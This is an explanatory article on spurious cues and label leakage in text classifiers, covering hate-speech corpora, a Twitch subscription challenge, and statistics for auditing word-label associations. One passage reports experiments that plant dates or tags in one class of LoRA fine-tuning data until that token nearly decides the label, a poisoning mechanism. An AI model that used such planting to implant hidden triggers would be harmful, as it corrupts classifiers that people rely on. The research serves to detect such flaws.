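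Developers can use held-out data to detect chance cues, but not the greeting. In new messages from the same channels, a chance token is equally likely to appear with either label, so a large weight on it raises the held-out loss. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out data will therefore choose a stronger penalty. The greeting, however, lowers the loss by about 1.4% compared with a classifier that ignores all tokens, both in the training data and in held-out data from a random split. If the greeting then moved from channel A to channel B, the same weight would raise the loss by 4%.

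Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, measured how misleading in-distribution validation can be. They trained a linear classifier on the output of DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, using data in which an artificial cue usually agreed with the label. They compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimization, a method that penalises reliance on cues whose strength differs between training sets. In all nine experiments, which covered three datasets and three ways of creating the cue, ordinary training scored 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points higher on in-distribution validation but 6.9 to 58.1 points lower when the cue reversed. Choosing by validation accuracy would therefore have selected the less robust classifier every time.

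An L2 penalty can even increase reliance on a stable cue. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied linear regression with core features, which determine the label, and spurious features, which are only correlated with the core ones. A simple case shows the effect. Let the label equal a core feature $x$, let a spurious feature $y$ have correlation $\rho$ with $x$, and let both have variance 1. With unlimited data and a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights, the weight on $y$ is

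$$w_y = \frac{\lambda\rho}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2}$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, the weight on $x$'s correlate is zero without a penalty, rises to 0.14 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.25 at $\lambda = 0.6$, then falls. Some of the weight moves from $x$ to its correlate because the penalty is smaller for two moderate weights than for one large one. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, for normally distributed data and enough examples, the penalty that minimises in-distribution test loss lies in the range where reliance on the spurious features still rises with the penalty. They also showed that a simple kind of very wide neural network behaves as if it had such a penalty even when the developer sets none.

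More data also affects the two kinds of cue differently. If a token has no link to the label, its estimated weight is typically off by about $2/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ occurrences, or 0.28 after 50 and 0.09 after 500. The greeting's weight stays at 0.87 while its standard error shrinks from 0.05 with 20,000 messages to 0.015 with 200,000, so more data from the same source makes the wrong answer more precise. As a collection grows, old chance cues weaken, but new rare words introduce others, so some will always remain without a penalty or a threshold.

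### How pretrained models split slang

Pretrained language models such as BERT learn from large amounts of text before they are trained on any labels, so they could in principle treat a greeting as only a greeting, provided they have learned the word. Their tokenizers have a fixed vocabulary and split other words into subwords, shorter pieces that are in the vocabulary. Kolla and colleagues found that BERT, which was pretrained on Wikipedia and books, splits "lol" into "lo" and "l", and also splits "bae" and "snatched". Splitting loses much of what the model might have learned about the word, but the same pieces still appear in the same order each time, so fine-tuning can attach a label to "lo" followed by "l" as it would to a whole word.

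Kolla and colleagues also tested BERTweet, a model similar to BERT that was trained on about 873 million tweets and keeps "lol" whole. It was more accurate than BERT on hate speech (82.4% versus 77.4%) and sentiment (70.4% versus 63.2%). But when they added words from an online slang dictionary to BERTweet's vocabulary, its accuracy fell to 79.4% on hate speech and 68.5% on sentiment, even though the tokenizer now kept those words whole. Each slang word occurred only three or four times in the dictionary examples, too few for the model to learn what it means. BERTweet's advantage probably comes from having seen slang in use. An emote that appeared last month will be new to any model trained before then.

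### How fine-tuning changes a word's neighbours

Even a familiar word can lose its meaning during fine-tuning. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed this with RoBERTa in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*. They filtered Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. In the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, they ensured that every comment containing "people" was toxic. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the model each word in its vocabulary on its own to get its vector, then listed the words whose vectors were most similar to those of the three target words.

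Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture", and afterwards they included "disappointing", "flawed" and "wasted". "Book" moved next to "perfect" and "remarkable", and "people" moved from "person" and "citizens" to "idiots" and "stupidity". The classifier treated "movie" like a word of real criticism because their vectors were now similar.

To measure the shift, Chew and colleagues gave each word's 100 nearest neighbours from before and after fine-tuning to a reference classifier trained on unfiltered data, and calculated how much its predictions changed. On a scale from 0 to 100, "movie" scored 67.4, compared with 0.09 when the training data were unfiltered. "Film", a near-synonym that they had not tied to a label, scored 0.03 in both cases. The words also moved, though less clearly, when only 80% or 90% of the examples followed the rule.

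They then tried to limit the damage with regularisers that keep the model close to its pretrained state. The simplest freezes the language model and trains only the final classification layer. Another penalises the squared difference between each parameter and its pretrained value, which is an L2 penalty centred on the pretrained model instead of zero. The table gives accuracy on test data with the same bias and on unfiltered texts that contain at least one of the target words.

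| Training method | Amazon, biased | Amazon, unfiltered | Jigsaw, biased | Jigsaw, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| Frozen language model | 89.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Penalty on parameter changes | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unfiltered data | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did little better than guessing on the unfiltered texts, and the penalty recovered most of the lost performance. It should work better than the usual L2 penalty because the pretrained model provides information from outside the labeled data, namely what "movie" meant before fine-tuning. The penalty has no earlier meaning to preserve for an emote that was not in the pretraining data.

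The movement of word vectors explains only part of the problem. Accuracy on the Amazon reviews still fell by 12 points in the frozen model, where the vectors can't move, because the final layer can learn by itself that "movie" goes with negative reviews. Better pretraining seems to help, since Chew and colleagues found smaller drops in models with stronger initial representations.

### Planting tokens in fine-tuning data

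Developers often adapt larger models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. A setting called the rank controls the size of those matrices. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models adapted this way learn planted cues. They inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into training texts of one class only. The models ranged from 22 million to 24 billion parameters, and the data included film reviews, financial texts and short biographies.

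In the most extreme test, the researchers put one date into every training review of one class and then added a date to all 25,000 test reviews. The classifier assigned 24,686 of them to that class, compared with 14,003 for a model trained without planted dates. When the researchers planted the dates in the other class, the classifier assigned 24,488 reviews to that class instead, so the date almost entirely determined the classification, regardless of what the review said.

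Natural cues are rarely this consistent, which makes the less extreme tests more informative. For these, Mateos Salles and colleagues altered half of the texts in one class, inserting tokens amounting to 10% of each text's length. They measured how much more accurate the classifier was on test reviews with matching planted tokens than on clean ones. At the lowest rank, the gap was 20.1 points for the 22-million-parameter model, 8.6 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.0 for Llama-3-8B. At the highest rank, the gaps were 7.0, 1.2 and 0.9 points, respectively. With a single planted token, the effect of rank reversed, and models trained at higher ranks relied more on the cue.

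Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that larger models and longer training don't solve the problem, but their figures only partly support this. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model still had a gap of 12.3 points, but training the smallest model for 30,000 steps instead of 500 reduced its gap at the lowest rank from 20.1 points to 5.3. Small gaps are also hard to interpret, because a model that already classifies nearly all clean reviews correctly has little accuracy left to gain from the planted token, even if it would follow the token when it conflicts with the rest of the review.

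Paraphrasing the text with another language model to clean it usually removed cues such as stray punctuation and markup, but it tended to keep dates and country names because they could be mistaken for content. It would probably keep usernames and channel names for the same reason.

### Large language models as classifiers

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a community's slant along with the task. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a language model on financial advice from Reddit that leaned to the political right. The model's answers on unrelated political topics then moved to the right. They attribute this to the way training updates add up, since questions about mortgages and pensions change the model in different ways, but a slant common to all the examples pushes it in the same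 direction each time. Under assumptions that formalise this explanation, they proved that the largest component of the total update approximates the shared trait. Blocking updates along that component more than halved the political drift. Their model wrote answers instead of assigning labels, but the same reasoning would apply to a token that appears in most training examples of one class.

Another approach leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small classifier on its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained an L2-penalized logistic regression this way to detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets, many of them entirely malicious or entirely harmless. With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier's AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation.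 It was 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. A separate classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

Fomin also looked at the 50 most heavily weighted features in a version of the classifier built on more interpretable inputs. For 14 of them, removing a single dataset from training cut the weight by at least half or reversed its sign. But switching off those 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. So deleting a few suspicious cues may do little to reduce a classifier's reliance on the training context.

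A developer can also skip training and ask a large language model for the label. The model then can't learn associations with a channel's emotes from a biased set of labelled messages, but it can still have associations from its earlier training. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases for which the patient's gender should not affect the answer. When they changed only one gender word, the answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, and most often for hypertension.

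Classifiers with high overall accuracy can still show such effects. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four large language models as hate-speech classifiers on 421 sentence templates, inserting the names of seven social groups into each. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) above 95%. Yet their errors depended on which group the sentence named, in a pattern similar to that of fine-tuned classifiers from 2021.

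## Which real datasets rewarded the wrong words?

The best-documented case is a collection of tweets that researchers have used for a decade to train and compare hate-speech classifiers. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, needed far more racist and sexist tweets than a random sample would contain; Founta and colleagues later estimated that at most 3% of tweets are abusive. Waseem and Hovy therefore searched Twitter by hand for common slurs and noted which other terms recurred in hateful tweets and which users were especially prolific. They then collected tweets through Twitter's search tool, using 17 terms that included "feminazi", "islam terrorism", "gamergate" and "MKR". "MKR" stands for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist comments.

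The searches returned 136,052 tweets. Waseem and Hovy labelled 3,383 of them as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither. ACL (2026), the main professional society for computational linguistics, gave their paper a Test-of-Time award.

Waseem and Hovy expected the searches to also return harmless uses of the same words, such as a tweet arguing against a ban on Muslims entering a country. But they noticed that two terms from the cooking show, "#mkr" and "kat" (apparently a contestant's name), were among the ten most frequent words in the sexist tweets. The letter sequence "kat" was also among their classifier's strongest signs of sexism. Klubička and Fernández (2018) found in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* that about 13.6% of the sexist tweets mentioned the show.

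### A suspiciously high score

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, compared the corpus with five other collections of abusive posts (Kaggle, Founta, Razavi, Warner and Kumar). They trained a FastText classifier, which averages learned word vectors, on each one. They also counted how many abusive posts contained at least one word from a lexicon of abusive words. F1 in the table is the average of the scores for abusive and non-abusive posts.

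| Collection | Source | Abusive posts with a lexicon word | F1 when trained on the same collection | Best F1 when trained on another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | 76.9% | 88.2 | 84.7 |
| Founta | Twitter | 75.9% | 87.3 | 85.8 |
| Razavi | Mixed | 64.7% | 83.3 | 76.2 |
| Warner | Mixed | 51.3% | 71.8 | 66.1 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Twitter | 44.4% | 80.5 | 64.8 |
| Kumar | Facebook | 32.7% | 70.4 | 62.5 |

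Abuse is harder to detect when it relies on sarcasm or stereotypes instead of abusive words, so scores should fall from the top of the table to the bottom. They do, except on the Waseem and Hovy corpus, where only classifiers trained on that corpus scored so high. The best classifier trained on another corpus scored 15.7 points lower, about twice the next-largest such gap.

Part of that gap probably comes from different definitions. Waseem and Hovy labelled racism and sexism, so an ordinary personal insult would count as abuse on Wikipedia but not in their corpus. The lexicon figures are also rough. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, found that 77% of the non-abusive posts in a Wikipedia sample contained a word from the same lexicon. Three native speakers they asked to check a smaller version of it rejected words such as "aloof" and "gossip".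 Neither problem explains Wiegand and colleagues' findings about individual words.

### Football, commentators and announcers

The table ranks words by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the abusive label in two Twitter datasets, the Waseem and Hovy corpus and the Founta collection. Unlike the Waseem and Hovy corpus, the Founta collection is close to a random sample.

| Rank | Waseem and Hovy | Founta |
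|---|---|---|
| 1 | commentator | bitch |
| 2 | comedian | n\*ggas |
| 3 | football | motherfucker |
| 4 | announcer | fucking |
| 5 | pedophile | n\*gga |
| 6 | mankind | idiot |
| 7 | sexist | asshole |
| 8 | sport | fuck |
| 9 | outlaw | fuckin |
| 10 | driver | pussy |

Many tweets in the Waseem and Hovy corpus discuss whether women are suited to be football commentators, often in sexist terms. "Football" and "announcer" therefore occur almost exclusively in abusive tweets.

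The Founta list looks much better, but two of its ten entries are forms of a word that many speakers of African-American English use without hostility. Razo and Kübler cite a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues in which annotators labelled fewer posts in that dialect as abusive when prompted to consider the writer's dialect and race. Near-random sampling avoids distortions from search terms, but it can't correct for annotators who misread a community's language.

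None of the 17 search terms concerns sport, which helps explain how "football" became so misleading. A football tweet could enter the corpus only if it contained one of the search terms or came in by another route, such as one of the prolific accounts. Let $p$ be the abusive share of all football tweets, and let $s_a$ and $s_h$ be the chances that an abusive and a harmless football tweet are collected. The abusive share of the collected football tweets is then

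$$\frac{p\,s_a}{p\,s_a+(1-p)\,s_h}$$

Suppose that 5% of all football tweets are abusive, but 90% of those in the corpus are. Abusive football tweets must then have been 171 times as likely to be collected as harmless ones. A search for "football" would have returned both kinds at the same rate, leaving the abusive share at 5%. So a keyword search needn't distort the link between that keyword and the label. A word is at risk when most of the tweets containing it were collected for some other reason.

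Wiegand and colleagues took a classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy corpus and tested it on 500 new tweets, chosen at random from those that mentioned football or sport. The classifier labelled 70% of them as abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were. At least 325 of the classifier's about 350 flags were therefore wrong.

They also measured how much the corpus's high score depended on such words. They removed 25 of the 100 words with the highest PMI, choosing ones they judged unrelated to abuse, such as "announcer" and "sport". This cut about 0.2% of the vocabulary and lowered F1 from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. Some search terms had also become cues. "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with non-abusive ones.

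The search terms include slurs, so removing them also removes some legitimate evidence. The drop from removing the 25 topic words, by contrast, probably understates the problem. Wiegand and colleagues chose the 100-word cutoff arbitrarily and expected more biased words below it. A retrained classifier can also use other words that reveal a tweet is about football commentators. Fomin saw the same kind of substitution when switching off 14 suspicious features barely changed a classifier's results.

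### One account and nearly all the racist tweets

Even without the 25 topic words, the classifier scored about ten points more than the best one trained on another dataset. Some of that advantage may come from how few users wrote most of the racist and sexist tweets. Waseem and Hovy reported that nine users had written all the racist tweets. When Klubička and Fernández downloaded the corpus in May 2017, about 4% of the tweets had disappeared. Five users had written the 1,942 racist tweets that were left, and one of them had written 1,927. Wiegand and colleagues identified this account as "Vile Islam" and put its share at 99%. Two more accounts, "Yes You're Sexist" and "Male Tears #4648", had posted over 70% of the sexist tweets.

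A classifier can benefit from this without seeing the author's name. Waseem and Hovy used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. With a random division, each test part would contain about 190 racist tweets by "Vile Islam", and the training data would contain about 1,720 more. The classifier could score well by learning that account's favourite topics and phrases. Waseem and Hovy also used the text of each author's profile as input. If the account kept the same profile throughout, the same few lines accompanied nearly every racist tweet and identified the account much as a username would.

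The labelling rules created another link between author and label, because the author could affect the label directly as well as through the words of the tweet. One rule counted an ambiguous tweet as offensive if it contained an offensive screen name and was on a topic covered by the other rules. An ambiguous remark about Islam could therefore be labelled differently depending on the account name attached to it.

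Klubička and Fernández also found that about 30% of the hateful tweets were marked as retweets, and that the labels did not distinguish people who repeated a hateful message to endorse it from people who quoted it to object. "Yes You're Sexist" sounds like the name of an account that calls out sexism. If so, many of its tweets may have been other people's remarks, perhaps including those about football commentators. The topic words and the author's habits would then be partly the same cue.

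This skew could make information about a tweet's author seem far more useful than it is. Wiegand and colleagues point to two classifiers from 2018, one by Qian and colleagues and one by Mishra and colleagues, that added such information to the text. Both groups tested their classifiers only on this corpus, where recognising one account is enough to find almost every racist tweet. A grouped split, which keeps all tweets by one author on the same side of the train/test line, would not easily fix the test because it would leave almost no racist tweets on one side. Klubička and Fernández concluded that the racist portion represents the output of five Twitter users and can't be called representative of racism.

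### Sampling method or source of the text?

The other collections also had misleading words. In the Warner collection, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" occurred in abusive posts, and "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the most predictive words because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. In the Kumar collection, common Arabic names such as "Nahid" were associated with abuse. Wiegand and colleagues blamed sampling by topic, the method used to build both of these collections and Waseem and Hovy's.

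But the six collections also came from different websites. Razo and Kübler removed that difference by applying both sampling methods to the same source. They used 312,737 labelled comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and 1.8 million from the commenting platform Civil Comments. From each set they drew random samples of 20,000 comments, and samples of the same size restricted to comments containing words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". They trained and tested a classifier within each sample. The table gives F1 for the abusive comments alone.

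| Source | Random sample | Topic sample |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65.6 | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | 33.7 | 28.9 |

Topic sampling lowered the score on both sites, in line with the earlier audit, but changing the site made a larger difference, 32 points for the random samples and 23 for the topic samples. On a narrower topic, Civil Comments posts that mentioned "Trump", F1 was 38.9, higher than in the random sample, possibly because more of those posts were abusive (13.6% against 8.1%). Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method. The size of that effect is uncertain because there were only two sources, and people may have labelled them differently.

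Razo and Kübler's experiment weakens the claim that topic sampling explains why scores differ between the six collections. It does not weaken the football result, because they measured how difficult each sample was and did not test whether the classifiers relied on topic words. Their samples also lacked the mechanism that distorted "football", because they drew posts with the chosen words from collections that already contained both harmless and abusive uses. About the same proportion of posts with those words was therefore abusive in the samples as in the source.

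These audits used small classifiers from 2019 and 2020, but topic cues also affect newer ones. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) describes a classifier built on NV-Embed, a large language model adapted to turn texts into vectors. The classifier tended to label harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people as hate, and to miss hateful tweets in discussions of the American right. It gave "They are stupid" a hate probability of 0.41, "White people are stupid" 0.53 and "Jews are stupid" 0.69. A higher score for a named group is defensible, because hate speech usually means an attack on a group, but the difference between the two groups' scores is harder to justify, since the insult is the same.

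### Subscriber emotes in the Twitch challenge

A 2020 competition produced a different kind of misleading cue. In *Towards Predicting the Subscription Status of Twitch.tv Users*, Kobs, Potthast and colleagues (2020) asked participants to predict whether a viewer had a paid subscription to a channel from the viewer's messages there. The training data contained 411 million messages from January 2020, covering 29.5 million viewer-channel pairs, about 8% of which were subscriptions. The test set had 90,000 other pairs, and half of its viewers did not appear in the training data.

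The code for a subscriber-only emote usually starts with a lower-case prefix based on the streamer's name, like the invented "zorkHype". The organisers left these codes in the messages by mistake.

One team, ItsBoshyTime, used them to read off the answer. (The organisers had asked teams to name themselves after emotes.) Its program worked in three steps:

1. It collected every word in the training messages that began with a lower-case letter and also contained a capital letter or a digit, and treated these words as the channel's emotes.
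2. For each test pair, it looked up the channel's list and predicted "subscribed" if the viewer had used anything on it.
3. If the channel was not in the training data, it predicted "not subscribed".

The four entries achieved the following results. Precision is the share of predicted subscribers who were subscribers, and recall is the share of actual subscribers the program found.

| Entry | Main information used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
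|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoyTECH | Activity of viewers and channels | 0.280 | 0.445 | 0.343 |
| CoolStoryBob | Words, game titles and counts of emotes and other features | 0.190 | 0.434 | 0.265 |
| ItsBoshyTime | Emotes on the channel's list | 0.481 | 0.178 | 0.259 |
| StinkyCheese | Message text and some activity data | 0.082 | 0.549 | 0.142 |
| Random guessing | None | 0.069 | 0.080 | 0.074 |

ItsBoshyTime had by far the highest precision, but about half of its positive predictions were wrong, probably in part because its rule for recognising emotes also matches ordinary gaming terms such as "ps4". Its recall was low because many subscribers never used a subscriber emote in the recorded messages.

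The winning entry, *Team voyTECH* (Bayer and Zouzias, 2020), used 26 measures, such as the length of a viewer's messages, the number of days the viewer was active in the channel and the games played there, but not what viewers wrote. Bayer and Zouzias found activity more informative than content. Kobs and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the competition as a whole, partly because *StinkyCheese*, which relied most on the text, came last. That comparison is not quite fair to text, because Loures, Fernandes and colleagues (2020) trained the *StinkyCheese* neural network on only 100,000 viewer–channel pairs, about 0.3% of those available, so it had little chance to learn the vocabulary of most channels.

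Like ItsBoshyTime, the CoolStoryBob entry benefited from subscriber emotes. *Detecting Potential Subscribers on Twitch* (Gärtner, Theissler and Fernandes, 2020) reports that the entry's strongest feature was the number of different subscriber emotes a viewer used. Leaving it out lowered F1 on the team's own test data from 0.323 to 0.301. The program recognised emotes by the typical form of their codes, a lower-case letter followed later by a capital, rather than by looking up a particular channel's emotes.

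### Why the emotes are leakage

Label leakage means that the input contains information that exists only because of the label. When a viewer subscribes, Twitch unlocks the emotes, and the viewer then types one. The label therefore causes the token, as it did with the moderator's note "removed by maria_77".

The slang greeting's link with toxicity came from a confounder, and the greeting did not predict toxicity within a single channel. But the link between "zorkHype" and subscription is strongest inside zork's own channel, where the emote is direct evidence that the viewer has paid. Adjusting for the channel would therefore not remove the leak.

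Unlike the moderator's note, subscriber emotes appear in new messages, so the program could still identify subscribers in channels it was trained on. But Twitch already knows who has subscribed. The competition was meant to find viewers who might be persuaded to subscribe, and those viewers can't normally use the emotes.

Gärtner and colleagues made this purpose explicit. They defined potential subscribers as the viewers whom the classifier labels as subscribers but who have not subscribed:

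$$P = \hat{Y}_{\text{sub}} \setminus Y_{\text{sub}}$$

Here $\hat{Y}_{\text{sub}}$ is the set of predicted subscribers and $Y_{\text{sub}}$ is the set of actual ones. A program with a perfect competition score would leave $P$ empty, so there would be nobody to advertise to. Judging from its scores, ItsBoshyTime labelled roughly 2,300 test pairs as subscriptions, of which about 1,200 were wrong. Those errors would be its advertising list, although a viewer who typed "ps4" is no more likely than anyone else to want a subscription.

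The program finds no subscribers in channels missing from the training data, because it has no list of their emotes. For channels with only a few training messages, the list may be incomplete. ItsBoshyTime's F1 was 0.05 in the quietest quarter of channels and 0.42 in the busiest quarter, where it narrowly beat the winning entry's 0.40. CoolStoryBob scored 0.18 in the quiet channels. Its other features probably helped, but recognising the form of an emote code also works for codes that a program has never seen. Subscribers get special emotes across Twitch, even though each code belongs to one channel.

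### Topic, author and leakage compared

The two datasets supply a real example of each source of spurious links described earlier: selection, confounding and labels that leave traces.

| Cue | How it became linked to the label | Where the link breaks |
|---|---|---|
| "Football" | The collection method brought in sexist football tweets far more often than harmless ones | Football tweets collected in another way |
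| The style and topics of "Vile Islam" | One account wrote nearly all the racist tweets | Racist tweets by other people |
| Subscriber emotes | Subscribing unlocks the emotes | Channels whose emotes the program has not seen |

A test on new authors would catch a classifier that recognises "Vile Islam", but it would not catch the emote leak. ItsBoshyTime scored 0.253 on viewers absent from the training data and 0.266 on the others, a negligible difference. The organisers held out viewers but not whole channels, so their test could not directly measure performance in a new channel.

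The size of the score is not a reliable warning either. Wiegand and colleagues became suspicious because a classifier did better than the difficulty of its data seemed to allow, and analysts often look for leakage when a result is nearly perfect. But ItsBoshyTime's overall F1 was only 0.26, the third highest of four. Many subscribers left no emote to find, so the score looked mediocre but legitimate even though the emotes directly reflected the label.

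## What can word and topic counts reveal?

The overall score did not reveal the subscriber emotes, but a list of the words associated with the "subscribed" label probably would have. An analyst can make such a list from the labelled texts alone, before training a classifier.

Duplicates must be removed before counting, because a bot message that appears 1,700 times would otherwise count as 1,700 pieces of evidence. They are common even in careful collections. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, dropped 10,679 duplicates from Founta and colleagues' 99,996 tweets, and Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, dropped 10,911 from the same collection. Many of the copies Ramponi and Tonelli found differed only in a link, so they replaced links and usernames with placeholders before comparing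 texts. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) also uses MinHash, which compares short numerical fingerprints of posts, to find near-copies.

### PMI and rare tokens

The word lists that exposed "football" and "commentator" ranked words by pointwise mutual information, the score that Lucy and Bamman applied to subreddits. With a label $c$ in place of the subreddit, the score for a token $t$ is

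$$\text{PMI}(t,c) = \log\frac{P(t,c)}{P(t)\,P(c)} = \log\frac{P(c \mid t)}{P(c)}$$

In the pooled two-channel data, 4,500 of the 20,000 messages (22.5%) are toxic. Of the messages with the greeting, 38.3% are toxic, so the greeting's PMI with the toxic label is log(0.383/0.225) = 0.53. Suppose "idiot" occurs in 400 messages, 360 of them toxic. Its PMI is log(0.9/0.225) = 1.39. If the misspelling "idoit" occurs in only one message, and that message is toxic, its PMI is log(1/0.225) = 1.49, the highest value possible in this dataset.

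Every other token that occurs only once, in a toxic message, ties with "idoit" for first place. Gardner and colleagues point out that PMI ranks words only by the label's share among the texts that contain them, and ignores how many such texts there are. Analysts therefore usually set a minimum count, but with a minimum of ten, the top of the list still tends to fill with words that occur just over ten times.

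### Could the link be chance?

Gardner and colleagues' test takes the number of texts into account. Let $n$ be the number of messages with the word, $\hat{p}$ the toxic share among them, and $p_0$ the share to expect if the word had no link to the label. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat{p}-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

It measures the gap between the two shares in standard errors. Gardner and colleagues used $p_0 = 1/3$ for a dataset with three equally common labels. For labels of unequal size, Fang, Do and colleagues (2023), in *CKBP v2*, set $p_0$ to the label's share of the whole dataset, which is 0.225 here. For the greeting,

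$$z = \frac{0.383-0.225}{\sqrt{0.225 \times 0.775/2100}} = \frac{0.158}{0.0091} = 17.4$$

A single word needs a $z$ of 2.33 to be significant at the 1% level. But testing 28,000 words, the vocabulary size in Gardner and colleagues' main example, would produce about 280 false positives at that level even if no word were linked to the label. The Bonferroni correction divides the 1% by the number of words, which raises the threshold to 4.96. The greeting is far above this threshold, but "idoit" has a $z$ of only 1.9, which is below even the uncorrected one.

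The formula relies on a normal approximation that fails for rare words. A token that appears in only eight messages, all toxic, has a $z$ of 5.2 and passes the test, but the exact probability of eight toxic messages in a row is 18 times the corrected limit. Fang and colleagues avoid such cases by skipping words that occur fewer than 20 times.

Common words, by contrast, can be flagged for a slight lean towards one label. For a word that occurs 2,100 times, a toxic share of 27% is already significant, so the list fills with ordinary words. In Gardner and colleagues' data, "for" and "to" had the two highest scores for one label. A random 24% of the same data had far fewer flagged words, so a long list may only mean that the dataset is large.

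Even a word's slight lean toward one label can affect a model's predictions. In 2021, Gardner and colleagues tested fine-tuned language models on single words. On their main dataset, the models gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for words with the highest $z$ for that label than for words with the lowest. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT and RoBERTa still use such patterns in the same kind of task. But statistical significance doesn't make a cue spurious. The insult "idiot" has a $z$ of 32.3, higher than the greeting's.

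### Log-odds with a prior

In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) faced the same problem with US Senate speeches by Democrats and Republicans. In speeches on abortion, the odds of using "baby" and its variants were 5.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, which is informative, but the odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high. To address this, Monroe and colleagues add imaginary occurrences of each word, based on how common it is in a larger body of text, before comparing how often the two groups use it.

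Let $y^T_w$ and $y^H_w$ be the number of times word $w$ occurs in toxic and harmless messages, and $n^T$ and $n^H$ the total numbers of words in them. The added occurrences are $\alpha_w$ for this word and $\alpha_0$ for all words together. The difference in log-odds is

$$\delta_w = \log\frac{y^T_w+\alpha_w}{n^T+\alpha_0-y^T_w-\alpha_w} - \log\frac{y^H_w+\alpha_w}{n^H+\alpha_0-y^H_w-\alpha_w}$$

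The score for ranking words is $\delta_w$ divided by its approximate standard error:

$$z_w = \frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y^T_w+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y^H_w+\alpha_w}}}$$

The added counts, called an informative Dirichlet prior, pull $\delta_w$ towards zero, so a word needs more evidence to stand out. In the abortion speeches, this moved "the", "you" and "not" out of the Republican top 20 and brought in "infant" and "brutal".

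The table shows the results of applying the methods to the two-channel data, with a slang word that occurs five times, always in toxic messages. The calculations assume that each message has ten words and uses no token more than once. The prior adds the pooled counts themselves, so $\alpha_0$ is 200,000. *Understanding the Sociocultural Dimensions of Mental Health Discourse in Arabic-Language X Communities* (2026) also takes its prior from the pooled data.

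| Token | Toxic uses | Harmless uses | PMI | Gardner z | Log-odds, 0.5 added to each count | Log-odds z with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idoit | 1 | 0 | 1.49 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| rare slang | 5 | 0 | 1.49 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| idiot | 360 | 40 | 1.39 | 32.3 | 3.4 | 15.3 |
| greeting | 805 | 1,295 | 0.53 | 17.4 | 0.8 | 8.6 |

With only 0.5 added to each count, the rare slang word ranks above "idiot". The pooled prior lowers the slang word's log-odds from 3.6 to 1.1, but it lowers those of "idiot" by the same amount, from 3.4 to 0.9, because it adds more to the counts of frequent words. The slang word falls in the ranking mainly because its standard error is 0.55, compared with 0.06 for "idiot".

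A prior from the whole platform can give a low score to slang that appears in only one class. Suppose a community's word makes up one in ten million words on the platform, so a prior of 200,000 words adds only 0.02 occurrences. If the word occurs 300 times in toxic messages and 30 times in harmless ones, its $z$ is 14.0. If it occurs 300 times in toxic messages and never in harmless ones, its $z$ is only 1.4, although it is the better predictor. The formula for the standard error assumes that a word's real count is much larger than its added count, which is false when the real count is zero. An analyst who uses an outside prior should therefore separately check words that are missing from one class.

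In *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform*, Nakandala, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016) used a Twitch-wide prior to compare chat in 200 women's and 200 men's channels. They kept only words that occurred in at least 100 of the channels, including 20 of each gender, so no word had a zero count. This filter suited their question about how viewers address streamers, but it would remove most channel slang from a search for spurious cues.

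### Recounting within each channel

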